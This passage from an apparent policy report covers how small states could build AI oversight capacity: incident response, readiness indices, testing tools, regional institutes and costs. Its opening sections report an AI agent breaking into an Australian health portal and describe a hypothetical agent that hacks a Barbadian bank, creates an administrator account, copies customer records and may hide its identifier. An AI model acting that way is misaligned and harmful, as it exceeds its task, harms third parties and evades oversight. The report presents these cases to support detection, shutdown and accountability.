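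OpenAI told Australia about the break-in on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That report dates the break-in to 18 July, but the AI Incident Database gives 18 June, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also gives June. If June is right, the email came 84 days after the break-in. Australia's own agencies had not noticed it, and officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them 12 days after the email. Australia is a rich country with an experienced cybersecurity agency, so Barbados could easily have waited longer to learn of a similar break-in.

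Suppose a foreign company asks its agent to compare interest rates across the Caribbean. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent finds a flaw in a Barbadian bank's website, creates an administrator account and copies 20,000 customers' records. The bank has never bought anything from the company. The times and amounts below are also invented.

#### With no baseline

Nobody notices all weekend. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 55 hours after the break-in, an engineer sees the unfamiliar account. She deletes it and rebuilds the server, which destroys the logs that showed where the intruder came from. At 10 a.m. she calls the bank's software supplier, and at 11 a.m. she calls the police, who open a file on an unknown hacker.

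Nobody warns the other banks that use the same software, and the agent gets into a second one that night. Either bank can take its website offline, but they can't ask the company to stop the agent because they don't know about it. Weeks later, the company finds the break-ins in its own records and emails a ministry's general address. By then, the two banks have spent $500,000 on investigators, repairs and compensation for customers. They bear the cost themselves, because almost all the surviving evidence belongs to the company they would have to sue.

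#### With a baseline

| Time on Saturday | What happens | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2:15 a.m. | Monitoring software wakes the bank's engineer | A rule that banks must watch for new administrator accounts |
| 2:40 a.m. | She copies the logs, then takes the website offline | A rehearsed plan |
| 3:00 a.m. | She calls the national contact point | A reporting threshold that needs no proof of loss |
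| 3:30 a.m. | The duty officer warns the other banks and traces the connection to a foreign cloud company | A trained response team |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cloud company shuts down the rented computer and alerts the customer who was using it | Contacts abroad |
| 6:00 a.m. | That customer, the AI company, confirms that the agent is its own, stops it and agrees to keep its records | An emergency number that somebody answers |
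| 10:00 a.m. | The contact point alerts neighbouring countries | A common form |

The second bank repairs the flaw before the agent reaches it, and the total cost falls to perhaps $100,000. Most of the saving comes from the first 90 minutes, when everybody involved is in Barbados. The later steps depend on foreign companies that may not act on a call from an official they have never met. If a company refuses, the duty officer can ask the authorities in its home country for help, and the banks can block the connection in the meantime.

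Investigators need records from both the bank and the company. The bank's logs show the time of each request, the network address it came from and which files the intruder opened. The company's records show the agent's instructions, the model version, the tools it used and which safeguards were on. If the times match, investigators can connect the agent to the break-in and see whether anyone told it to break in. The contact point should therefore use the first call to ask the company to preserve its records, before anyone discusses blame.

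Tracing the agent may be the hardest step, because its traffic can look like that of any other program on a rented computer. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister called for agents to have verifiable identities, auditable actions and revocable permissions, according to the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. Lee reports that Singapore's monetary authority is working with Ant International, Mastercard and Visa on ways to identify agents across their payment networks. An identifier could shorten the search from hours to minutes, but an agent that evades a bank's controls might also hide its identifier.

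#### Who can stop the agent

The bank can disconnect itself, the cloud company can turn off the computer, and the AI company can stop the agent everywhere. The Barbadian government can order only the bank to act. A contractual right to stop the agent would not help either, since nobody in Barbados bought it.

Companies that signed the Paris Call promised to build mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, but they did not promise to use them when a foreign government asks. The promise also could not cover an agent that somebody else built on a downloaded open-weight model. Barbados would need to contact the cloud company if such an agent ran in the cloud, or get help from police abroad if it ran on a private computer.

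#### Who pays

Even with a baseline, the bank would probably bear the loss at first. To recover its $100,000, it would have to show that the company's agent caused the loss and that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The company could reply that the bank had not fixed a known flaw. A lawsuit abroad could easily cost more than the bank stood to win.

Criminal law may not help, because many computer crime laws require intent. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that nobody had asked the agent to get past the website's defences. An Australian inquiry was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to ABC News. Signatories of the Paris Call recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but a $100,000 loss at one bank is unlikely to qualify.

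Until governments settle who is liable, Barbados could require its banks to carry insurance that explicitly covers break-ins by AI agents. The insurer would pay the bank quickly and could then try to recover the money from the AI company, using resources and experience that a small bank lacks. In November 2026, Barbadian financial regulators found no measurable evidence that AI posed a risk to the whole financial system, but they urged closer monitoring (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). The regulators could start that monitoring by asking each bank how soon it would notice a new administrator account created at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

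## Measuring a country's stage and setting levels

A government that wants legal powers, testing and an incident system first has to find out how much of each it already has. Several assessments compare countries on AI, but most measure readiness to adopt or build it, so a country can score well and still be unable to stop a dangerous chatbot.

### Five ways to assess a country

Two of the main instruments produce no ranking. UNESCO launched one of them, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, in December 2022, after member states asked for help finding their place along what UNESCO calls "a continuum of dimensions". UNESCO and the country share the work, according to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, and a local partner may do much of it. In Chile, the first country to publish a final report, a consulting firm completed the assessment in less than a year, according to indicelatam.cl.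 In India, UNESCO worked with a law firm and drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit includes a questionnaire that governments fill in themselves. It has 85 questions, each with four possible answers: "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes / Implemented" (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the designers avoided numerical scales because these can be hard to interpret and might suggest that the OECD was scoring or ranking countries.

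The other three give each country a score. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights, using 69 indicators of how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases its AI Preparedness Index on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024). The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI. It hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence on laws, policies and whether governments apply them, according to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026).

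| Instrument | Who scores | Countries | Latest result | Part about safety governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO methodology | UNESCO and the country, often with a local partner | About 50 | Written findings | Governance is one theme, beside others such as skills and infrastructure |
| Oxford Insights index | The consultancy's researchers | 195 | United States first, then France and Britain | One of six pillars, and part of another |
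| IMF index | The IMF, from country statistics | 174 | Singapore 0.80, India 0.49 (2023 data) | At most one of four areas |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | One local expert per country | 135 | Norway first with 74.66; average about 35 out of 100 | One of five dimensions, and parts of the others |
| OECD toolkit | The government itself | Open to all | No scores | About 15 of 85 questions, on a generous count |

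None of the five involves watching a state do the work. The OECD's questions cover incident reporting, AI procurement, redress and a public register of government systems, all parts of the baseline, but none covers whether a public body can test a model. The closest concerns "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. A government could also truthfully answer "Yes / Implemented" on incident reporting even if nobody reads the reports. "No" and "Don't know" share a box, so a ministry that has no register would give the same answer as one that has never checked whether it has one.

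Rwanda scores 78.75 and Singapore 78.30 on Oxford Insights' governance pillar. Singapore has led international tests of AI models in ten languages, so the pillar can hardly be a measure of the ability to test. Kenya scores 70.63, although it has no dedicated AI regulator and a Senate committee has recommended shelving the bill that would have created one.

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring capacity because its researchers looked separately for policies and for signs that governments were applying them. They found such signs in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its own AI systems. But signs of implementation can include a budget or a consultation, and a state can have both without ever having tested a product.

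Specialist instruments fill only some of the gaps. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* covers attackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems, but not failures that involve no attack, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine.

### Kyrgyzstan in two rankings

Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th of 195 countries in the Oxford Insights index, and Singapore ranks seventh. But in the Global Index on Responsible AI, Kyrgyzstan scores 51.64 and ranks second in Asia, ahead of South Korea (47.69) and Singapore (45.21).

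The two indices disagree partly because they have different purposes. Oxford Insights gives credit for computing power, a mature AI industry and digital public services, and Kyrgyzstan has much less of these than Singapore. But the disagreement remains even on Oxford Insights' governance pillar alone, where Kyrgyzstan scores 30.98 and Singapore scores 78.30.

The rest probably comes from what each index counts as governance. Singapore relies on existing laws, voluntary guidance and testing tools, according to the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers subjects such as children's rights, gender and labour protection, so a country with AI policies on many of these could outscore one with better testers but fewer policies.

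Scores may also depend on who does the research. A local expert can find a Kyrgyz law that a foreign team would miss. But with only one expert per country, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects good governance or generous scoring. Neither index shows whether a ministry in Bishkek could test a chatbot before buying it.

Ranks are unreliable even within one index. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the Philippines had reached 49th place. Oxford Insights then corrected errors in its data, and in January the country was 43rd. A grant for countries ranked 45th or lower would have been open to the Philippines in December but not in January, even though only the index's data had changed. India is 27th in the Oxford Insights index but was 72nd in the IMF's, according to NDTV.

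A country's ranking also depends on who compiles it. China came second in an AI governance index from Fudan University in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Oxford Insights ranks China eighth, though its researchers think they have probably underestimated the country. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, China is fifth in Asia.

### How to sort states

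Some researchers sort countries into types instead of ranking them. The AGILE Index, for example, has four profiles that run from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers", according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025). The most detailed typology for developing countries comes from Fudan. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, combine a country's capability with its priorities:

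- Development-first states, such as Kenya and Rwanda, have low to medium capability and treat AI mainly as a means of improving farming, health and education.
- Rule-balancing states, such as Malaysia and Thailand, have medium capability and prefer flexible regional guidelines.
- Sovereignty-shaping states, such as India and Brazil, have medium-high capability and try to write rules of their own.
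- External-embedding states, such as Fiji and most Caribbean countries, have weak capability and adopt rules from the European Union, UNESCO or regional bodies.

The typology is useful for predicting what a government will want from negotiations, but less useful as a guide to capacity. Cai and Guan put Uruguay in the last group, although it is 55th in the Oxford Insights index, ahead of Kenya, and its governance score of 84.50 is higher than Singapore's. About 92% of Uruguayans use the internet, compared with 35% of Kenyans. Uruguay's place in the group seems to depend more on where its rules come from than on what it can do. Cai and Guan warn that their types describe policy positions at one moment and that publishing an AI strategy is not the same as being able to govern AI.

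Income would be the simplest basis for sorting countries under a baseline. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) reports that advanced economies average 0.68 on the IMF's index and low-income countries 0.32. But the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* identifies 24 countries that score higher on the index than the sophistication of their economies would predict. Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. Regulation and ethics contributed most to these higher-than-predicted scores in every income group, perhaps because a privacy law and a small AI office cost much less than a data centre. This is encouraging, though the index does not measure how well such an office works.

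Sorting countries by income can also put them at the wrong level. Suppose a middle-income country uses one chatbot to answer 5,000 tax questions a month, while a poorer neighbour's clinics use one for 500,000 medical conversations. Sorting by income would require more testing in the first country, where errors could do much less harm.

The amount of AI in use is a better guide. The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from assessments of 26 countries. Once AI has entered a country through purchases and vendors' platforms, it argues, assessing readiness is less about preparation and more about identifying which shortages are holding the country back and where it is becoming dependent.

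Exposure to harm matters most, and it depends on how many people a system reaches and what its worst likely mistake would do to them. Recorded incidents are a poor measure of this because the countries with the weakest reporting record the fewest. A government can estimate exposure by recording the number of users and the worst plausible error for each entry in its own register of AI systems. A survey of what people ask chatbots on their phones would cover some of what the register misses.

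States should therefore test more as their exposure grows, but even a state that buys no AI needs to be able to respond to incidents. Income still matters for how much help a state receives and how long it has to reach the minimum.

### A ladder of levels

The ladder below combines the three components with the lessons from health, aviation and finance. No government or international body has adopted it, and the time limits are illustrative. To reach a level, a state must pass the tests for that level and every level below it.

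| Level | Powers and purchasing | Testing | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing in place | Nobody knows which AI systems ministries use | Ministries take the supplier's word | Reports have nowhere to go |
| 1: first steps | After a surprise request, the responsible body produces a list of the government's high-stakes AI systems within a day | An official produces a test result for the version and language in use, and explains what the test left out | A person answers a trial report within two working days |
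| 2: working minimum | In a drill, the body gets a system switched off and its replacement running within 24 hours | Given an unfamiliar chatbot, the state obtains a graded test in a local language within four weeks | An unannounced exercise reaches the duty officer within an hour, even at night |
| 3: advanced | Records show that a supplier fixed a product or lost a contract because of a fault the government proved | Testers find most of the faults that outside assessors have planted in an AI agent | When 40 clinics report the same fault in one morning, every clinic that uses the system gets a warning that day |

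The tests measure what officials can do on the day of the assessment, so a strategy, a draft law or a plan to hire testers does not count towards a level. This is stricter than the OECD's questionnaire, which has separate answers for "Planned" and "In progress", and it would discourage some governments, so Level 1 is meant to be achievable within months. Most of it requires a spreadsheet, an email address and a few conscientious officials.

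A state can use outside help to reach a level. For example, a neighbouring country's laboratory can test a chatbot the government is considering buying, as long as one of the state's own officials can interpret the result and decide whether to buy it. The ladder leaves out the extra duties of states that host frontier developers. Such a state could reach level 3 in every column without ever inspecting a model before release.

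A government could reach a high level and still use AI to violate people's rights. For example, a state that can shut down a faulty chatbot may also use facial recognition against protesters. The Global Index on Responsible AI found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of its 135 countries, and its publishers want a shared minimum standard that protects people's rights. Assessors would need to report on rights separately, so that a fast response to incidents does not offset abuse.

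#### Scoring a small island state

A hypothetical island state with 300,000 people reaches level 3 in both purchasing and testing. Last year its purchasing office cancelled a contract after proving that a benefits system had wrongly rejected disabled applicants. Its university tests AI products for two neighbouring governments and found four of the five faults that assessors had planted in a booking agent.

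The assessors then try to report a made-up case of a chatbot giving a child the wrong dose. They call the published number at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and nobody answers. They also write to the published address, which belongs to a retired official, and get no reply within two working days, so the state is at level 0 for incidents.

| | Powers and purchasing | Testing | Incidents | Average | Lowest |
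|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This island | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A second island | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both islands reach the working minimum on average, but only the second reaches it if every component must be at level 2 or higher. The first island's government would learn exactly what to fix, and fixing it would cost far less than what it has already built.

The stricter rule makes sense because the components depend on one another. To stop a fault that appears after launch, people have to report it, confirm it, and order the system off. Suppose the first island receives only 10% of the reports it should, but succeeds at confirming faults and ordering shutdowns 90% of the time at each step. It would stop 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%, of these faults. A second island that succeeds 60% of the time at all three steps would stop 0.6³, or about 22%, even though its average success rate is slightly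 lower. These figures are invented, and they ignore the faults that the first island's better testers would catch before launch.

Averages can also mislead in published indices. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the final score in the 2024 Oxford Insights index was a simple average of three pillars, so a strong technology sector could offset a weak government. The 2025 edition evidently weights its six pillars unequally, since a simple average would put Australia ahead of Singapore, but Australia ranks two places behind. Changing the weights alters how much a strength in one pillar can offset a weakness in another, but some offsetting is still possible.

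Requiring the minimum in every component means that one piece of bad luck can fail a capable state. If such a state passes each of the three level 2 tests 90% of the time, it will pass all three only 73% of the time. One retry for each test raises that to 97%. But retries also help states that are not ready: a state with a 20% chance of reaching its duty officer would have a 36% chance with two attempts. Assessors could reduce this problem by holding the second exercise some weeks later, again without warning. They should also publish all three component levels, so that a state that improves its testing from 0 to 2 gets credit while still setting up its telephone line.

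### How often to revise the levels

Existing measurements go out of date quickly. The Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026, covers evidence only up to the end of September 2025, and people still cite the IMF's figures for 2023. By the time such results appear, ministries may be buying quite different AI systems.

Constant revision causes a different problem. In 2025, Oxford Insights stopped measuring how ready governments were to use AI in public services and began measuring, more broadly, how far they could use AI to benefit the public. The new question may be better, but it makes a country's rise or fall since the previous edition hard to interpret. A poor state that has spent two years working towards a target also has reason to be angry if the target changes.

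The ladder's levels describe tasks, such as switching off a system, that will probably outlast any particular model. The levels and time limits could stay fixed for three years while assessors choose a new product for the testing exercise each year, perhaps a medical chatbot in 2027 and a booking agent in 2028. If a serious new risk appeared in the meantime, assessors could add a test immediately but leave it out of the score for the first year. Each result should carry its date and the version of the ladder, and lapse after two or three years.

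Several bodies could help with revisions, though member states have not given any of them the job. The UN's scientific panel could use its annual report to identify which new AI capabilities need a new test. The International AI Safety Report, a separate review, had more than 100 expert authors in 2026 and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so its experts might not want to set levels for governments. The OECD already has staff and a process for updating its toolkit, and it checks its database of national policies twice a year. But its members are mostly rich countries, and other countries may object if it sets a minimum for them.

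Scientists can judge whether an old test still works, but how much to demand of a poor state is a political decision. It would therefore make sense for a small technical group to draft the yearly exercises from the scientific panel's findings, and for governments to approve any change to the levels at the UN's Global Dialogue. The group should include officials from states near the lowest level, because someone who has run a three-person office in Barbados will know better than most scientists whether a one-hour limit is realistic at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

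## Shared software, test sets, computing and regional institutes

An office with three staff can get an unfamiliar chatbot tested within four weeks only if most of its tools and some of its people come from elsewhere. Many of the tools are already free, but people are harder to find, because every shared tool needs someone who can run it and someone who can judge the results.

### Free evaluation software

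Evaluation software sends a list of questions to a model, records the answers, scores them and keeps a log. A small ministry can manage without it at first, since typing 300 questions into a chatbot at two minutes each takes only ten hours. The software becomes worthwhile when the ministry wants to ask each question five times, or to repeat the test after every model update.

Britain's AI Security Institute released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to the code, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests. The institute has a strong reason to maintain Inspect because it runs many of its own evaluations on it. The latest dated release is version 0.3.271, from 26 September 2026, according to the institute's *inspect-ai* (2026), which suggests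 a new version about every three days. Updates can change how a test runs, so a ministry comparing results from year to year should keep a copy of the version it used.

Singapore's Moonshot is aimed more at organisations that build applications on top of a model, such as a local firm that sells a chatbot to a clinic. Users can run it from a web page once somebody has installed it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) describes the original edition as a beta version, and its developers were still changing it on 3 February 2026. Singapore's regulator has since offered a finished edition, which runs tests automatically whenever a firm updates its product. IMDA's *moonshot cicd* explains that the first tests are for applications that answer questions. The clinic's chatbot is one such application, but an AI agent that makes bookings would need different tests.

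| | Inspect | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Made for | Researchers who test models and agents | Organisations that build or run applications |
| Price | Free, open-source | Free, open-source |
| Ready-made tests | Coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour, tasks for agents | Invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of data, trick prompts |
| Skill needed | Python programming; sealed-off test environments for agents | Python to install the original edition; software deployment for the finished one |
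| Evidence of use | Specialist evaluators and some governments | 26 downloads in a week of February 2026 |

The sealed-off environments matter because an agent under test may run harmful code. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists several systems that Inspect can use to create them, including Docker and Kubernetes. A cloud engineer can set these up as routine work, but few health ministries employ one.

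IMDA also offers a separate laptop application that helps staff assess an organisation against 11 AI governance principles and produces a summary report. An official who cannot program could use it to question a supplier, but it checks how the supplier manages AI, not whether the chatbot's answers are safe.

### Test sets and other collections

Public test sets are most useful for questions that don't depend on the country, such as whether a model will help write a fraudulent email. Inspect Evals is the largest collection described here, and a London non-profit now maintains it. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals* accepts code only from pre-approved contributors. Other people can report a faulty test and send logs that show the problem, or add their own test to a public register and keep the code themselves. A Kenyan university could therefore make a Kiswahili test easy for others to find, but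 would have to maintain it itself.

Several free guides help a ministry decide what to test. Dias points to the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which collects more than 1,600 risks from 65 lists. A small office could not test for all of them, but it could pick the ten that apply to a medical chatbot. UNESCO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence have published a step-by-step guide to red teaming. That guide may be more useful than either piece of software to a ministry that has many nurses but no programmers.

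Ministries could also pool the test questions they write. If six ministries each wrote 60 questions about symptoms and medicines, they would all have 360 to use. Each ministry would still have to replace questions about medicines its clinics don't stock, and native speakers would have to check the wording.

Developers may provide more material. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said, in the session transcribed by Digital Watch, that leading AI companies committed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 to sharing data on how people use their models and to multilingual performance benchmarks. Results by language would help a ministry choose which two or three models to test, but it would still need to test the finished product itself.

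### Access to models

Testing a single product that uses a closed model incurs only small fees. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that put 17.4 million questions to 30 models. It required $38,001 in fees for the closed models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Each question and its answer averaged about 700 tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. At that length, a ministry that asks 300 questions five times each would use about a million tokens, and the fee would be about $10 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

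Testing agents costs more because they take many steps. If each task uses half a million tokens, a test with 156 tasks would cost $780 at the same price per token. That is still much less than the salaries of the people who design the tasks and check what the agent did.

Access before a model's release is much harder to get. In 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, secured promises of it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Barbados is unlikely to get such a promise, but it can run its own tests on the product on sale.

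Officials can also read what developers have already disclosed. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on their practices under the G7's Hiroshima code, according to the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). An official can read one of these reports in an afternoon without knowing how to program. Because the developers wrote the reports themselves, the reports are more useful for finding questions to ask a supplier than as proof of safety.

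### Regional pools of processors

According to Xinhua, participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors that governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide. The pools are still a proposal.

Many safety tests would not need a shared pool of processors. When a ministry tests a closed model, the model runs on the developer's computers, and the ministry can send its questions from an ordinary laptop. A pool would help a state that wants to run an open-weight model itself, since Dias reports that only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI. The state could instead rent processors on Google's cloud service, where Dias puts the price at between about $500 a month for the weakest and $64,000 for the most powerful.

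If six states shared the most powerful option all year, it would cost $768,000, or $128,000 each. If each state needed only four weeks of testing, renting it separately for that time would cost each about $59,000, assuming the provider charged the same rate for short periods. The shared machine would be idle for 28 weeks a year. Sharing would be cheaper only if each state used it for about nine weeks.

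A pool of processors built only for testing is therefore probably a poor investment. It makes more sense if the processors also run public services. For example, they could run a service that answers patients' questions during the day and run tests at night. The states would then need rules on who goes first, because all six might want to test a new model in the same week.

Privacy law may limit what data states can send to a shared computing pool. Some developing countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, as Dias notes, so a ministry might be unable to send patients' real conversations to a neighbouring state for processing. Invented test questions avoid this problem. The pool would also need engineers, since the largest open-weight models are difficult enough to host that the British institute's playbook has a separate part on it.

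### Whether free tools are enough

Free tools and one competent programmer may well be enough to test a question-answering chatbot once, but they are not enough to sustain testing for years or to test agents safely.

The British institute acknowledges that evaluators using Inspect also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to record and control their use of paid models, and computing power. It published its playbook so that others would not have to work this out from scratch, and organisations can adopt it one part at a time.

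Learning the software also takes time. Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating frontier models, tried Inspect for three months before giving up its own system. If a ministry's only data engineer also needed three months and cost $40,000 a year, learning the free software would cost $10,000, or a thousand times the model fees for the small test above.

There is little evidence that governments with few specialists use this software. The British institute lists the specialist evaluators Apollo Research and METR as users of Inspect, along with unnamed government institutions. For Moonshot, DepScope's *aiverify-moonshot* (2026) lists 26 downloads a week, but that count covers only one download source and misses anyone who copied the code directly. Small ministries also have little reason to announce which software they use. Still, none of this suggests that free software has led many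 governments to start testing.

Keeping staff may be the hardest part. Kore and Dhawan report that several national institutes have struggled to hire and keep technical experts because AI companies pay much more. Dias found that skilled people in developing countries often leave for better pay and prospects in richer ones. The Caribbean has the same problem, according to the *CCAITF Draft Interim Report* (2025), which a regional task force wrote for the Caribbean Telecommunications Union.

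Suppose each of six governments has one engineer who can run the tests, and each engineer independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one government loses its engineer that year is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. That government might then have nobody who can use the shared software, even though it is free.

### Networks of institutes and researchers

A state can borrow expertise by joining a network, but the networks differ greatly in whom they admit and what they offer.

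| Network | Who belongs | What it could offer a small state | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of national institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Joint tests and agreed methods | No published procedure |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Southeast Asian governments | A permanent place to discuss shared risks | Membership of ASEAN |
| UN-linked capacity-building network | Institutions nominated by 14 countries | Training and contacts | The government nominates an institution |
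| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research organisations | Test sets and purchasing guidelines | A local university or non-profit takes part |

The international network of national institutes has the most technical experience. It still had the same ten members in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Britain coordinates it, according to the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's public statements list its members and aims but no fee, entry test or way to apply. India and China both have institutes but neither is a member, so having an institute is evidently not enough to join.

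Outsiders can still use much of what the network produces. In 2026 it completed its first guide for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and keep proper records. France's institute also published advice for evaluators with few resources. It recommends first deciding which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and then starting with a quick test. A test is not worth running if no result would change the decision, for example when a ministry will buy a chatbot whatever its score.

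Members of the network have more say over the methods than other states do. NIST (2026), for example, says the American institute will use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests. A state outside the network can copy the resulting guide but has little chance to object if the guide requires more staff or computing than the state has.

Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, complained at the launch of the Global South Network that his country was the only one from the Global South among the international network's members. Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab helped found the new network, expects many countries to have no safety institute of their own in the near future. The network's founders also include ITS Rio in Brazil and a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They announced five projects for the first year:

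- test sets for several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- purchasing guidelines for governments
- better evaluation methods, beginning with AI's effects on jobs
- an assessment of health information systems

The purchasing guidelines and the health project could directly help a ministry buying a medical chatbot. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the network is also preparing a report on safety risks and missing infrastructure in the Global South, due in time for the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. The same document describes a continuing dependence on the Global North for computing, infrastructure and safety expertise, which a network of researchers cannot end by itself.

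The UN-linked network is open to governments without an institute. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries that have nominated institutions, including Guinea, Rwanda, Senegal, and Trinidad and Tobago. ASEAN's network began under Malaysia's chairmanship in 2025. The Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo wants a permanent institution that outlasts individual governments and has enough power to enforce standards.

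Joining every network would be a mistake for a small office. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, warned that several networks were starting at once and should coordinate instead of competing. An officer who attends one week-long meeting a year for each of four networks loses a month of work. A three-person office might do best to join the network that uses its languages and follow the others online.

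#### Secondments

A secondment sends an official to work temporarily at another institute, or brings in an expert from one. The official learns by running real tests and returns with contacts who can help. But a six-month secondment leaves a three-person office with two people, and the host institute or a company may offer the official a permanent job.

Receiving an expert is often easier. An engineer from Singapore could spend a month in Bridgetown, set up the software and run one test alongside local staff, who would then run the next themselves. Richer countries already use similar arrangements to get around high salaries. Kore and Dhawan mention joint appointments with universities, rotating fellowships and sabbaticals from industry. Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, has suggested connecting developing countries with the red teams of large technology companies. A government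 that accepted a company's help would need somebody else to test that company's products.

### What the existing institutes look like

Small states have few AI safety institutes of the right size to copy. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, compares existing and planned institutes in 11 jurisdictions, including Kenya, India, Brazil and China. It concludes that countries setting up new institutes may be unable to copy the older ones fully, because these countries have less money and face different local risks, such as bias and low digital literacy.

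Canada allocated $36.5 million to its AI safety institute in 2025 and the European Union $51 million, according to Dias, compared with India's initial $2 million. Britain's institute hired more than 30 technical researchers in about its first year. The institutes do different work, so these figures are a poor guide to efficiency, but even India's allocation is more than most small states could spend.

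Most of the early institutes do research, test models and exchange information, but they generally cannot give companies orders. The European Union is an exception because it put its safety unit inside the office that enforces the AI Act. Brazil has announced an institute that will focus on environmental applications.

An institute's mandate can also change without warning to the countries that rely on it. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work. A Caribbean government worried that a benefits system treats some applicants unfairly would therefore have to look elsewhere for a test. This is a reason for small states to have some testers who answer to them.

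### Six small states, separately or together

Six small states could each run a four-person unit. Or they could share one twelve-person unit and keep a contact officer in each capital. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- A national official costs $40,000 a year, including pension and office space. The shared unit pays $60,000 because its specialists may have to move abroad.
- Each national unit spends $10,000 a year on access to models.
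- Each rents a basic processor all year and the most powerful option for half a month, at the cloud prices Dias gives. That comes to $38,000.
- The states use many of the same models, so the shared unit needs only half as much access and computing in total.
- The shared unit spends $10,000 a year per state on travel.

| Annual cost | Six national units | Shared unit and six contact officers |
|---|---|---|
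| Staff | 24 | 18 |
| Salaries | $960,000 | $960,000 |
| Access to models | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Computing | $228,000 | $114,000 |
| Travel | – | $60,000 |
| Total | $1,248,000 | $1,164,000 |
| Per state | $208,000 | $194,000 |

Sharing saves only 7%, because higher pay offsets most of the saving from employing six fewer people. If the shared unit could hire specialists for $40,000, the saving would rise to 26%. If it had to pay them more than $67,000, separate units would be cheaper. The saving also depends on how much the states' AI systems have in common. If the states used no models in common, the shared unit would cost $60,000 more than separate units.

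Sharing is easier to justify by what a shared staff could do. A four-person national unit might have a head, an engineer, a procurement lawyer and an incident officer, and testing would stop if the engineer left. A shared twelve-person unit could employ three engineers. If each had an independent 20% chance of leaving in a year, the chance of losing all three would be under 1%. The shared unit could also hire a security specialist and a statistician, who would not have enough work in a single state.

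A shared unit also has disadvantages. Suppose eight of the twelve people test products, in pairs, and each test takes four weeks. If all six states asked for a different test in the same week, two would have to wait four weeks, whereas six separate units could start immediately. A dispute over the shared budget could stop testing in all six countries. By paying 50% more than national governments, the unit might also hire away the few experts those governments have.

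States that buy little AI could start with six specialists instead of twelve. If the other costs stayed the same, the total would be $804,000 a year, or $134,000 per state. For a country of 280,000 people, that is about 50 cents per resident.

The CTU draft already outlines such an arrangement for the Caribbean. It proposes shared oversight mechanisms, model laws, and common standards for purchasing and audits across CARICOM, the region's main political and economic bloc. Model laws would make a shared unit more useful because, if all six states gave their responsible bodies the same power to demand records, the unit could write one request to a supplier instead of six.

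#### What each state has to keep

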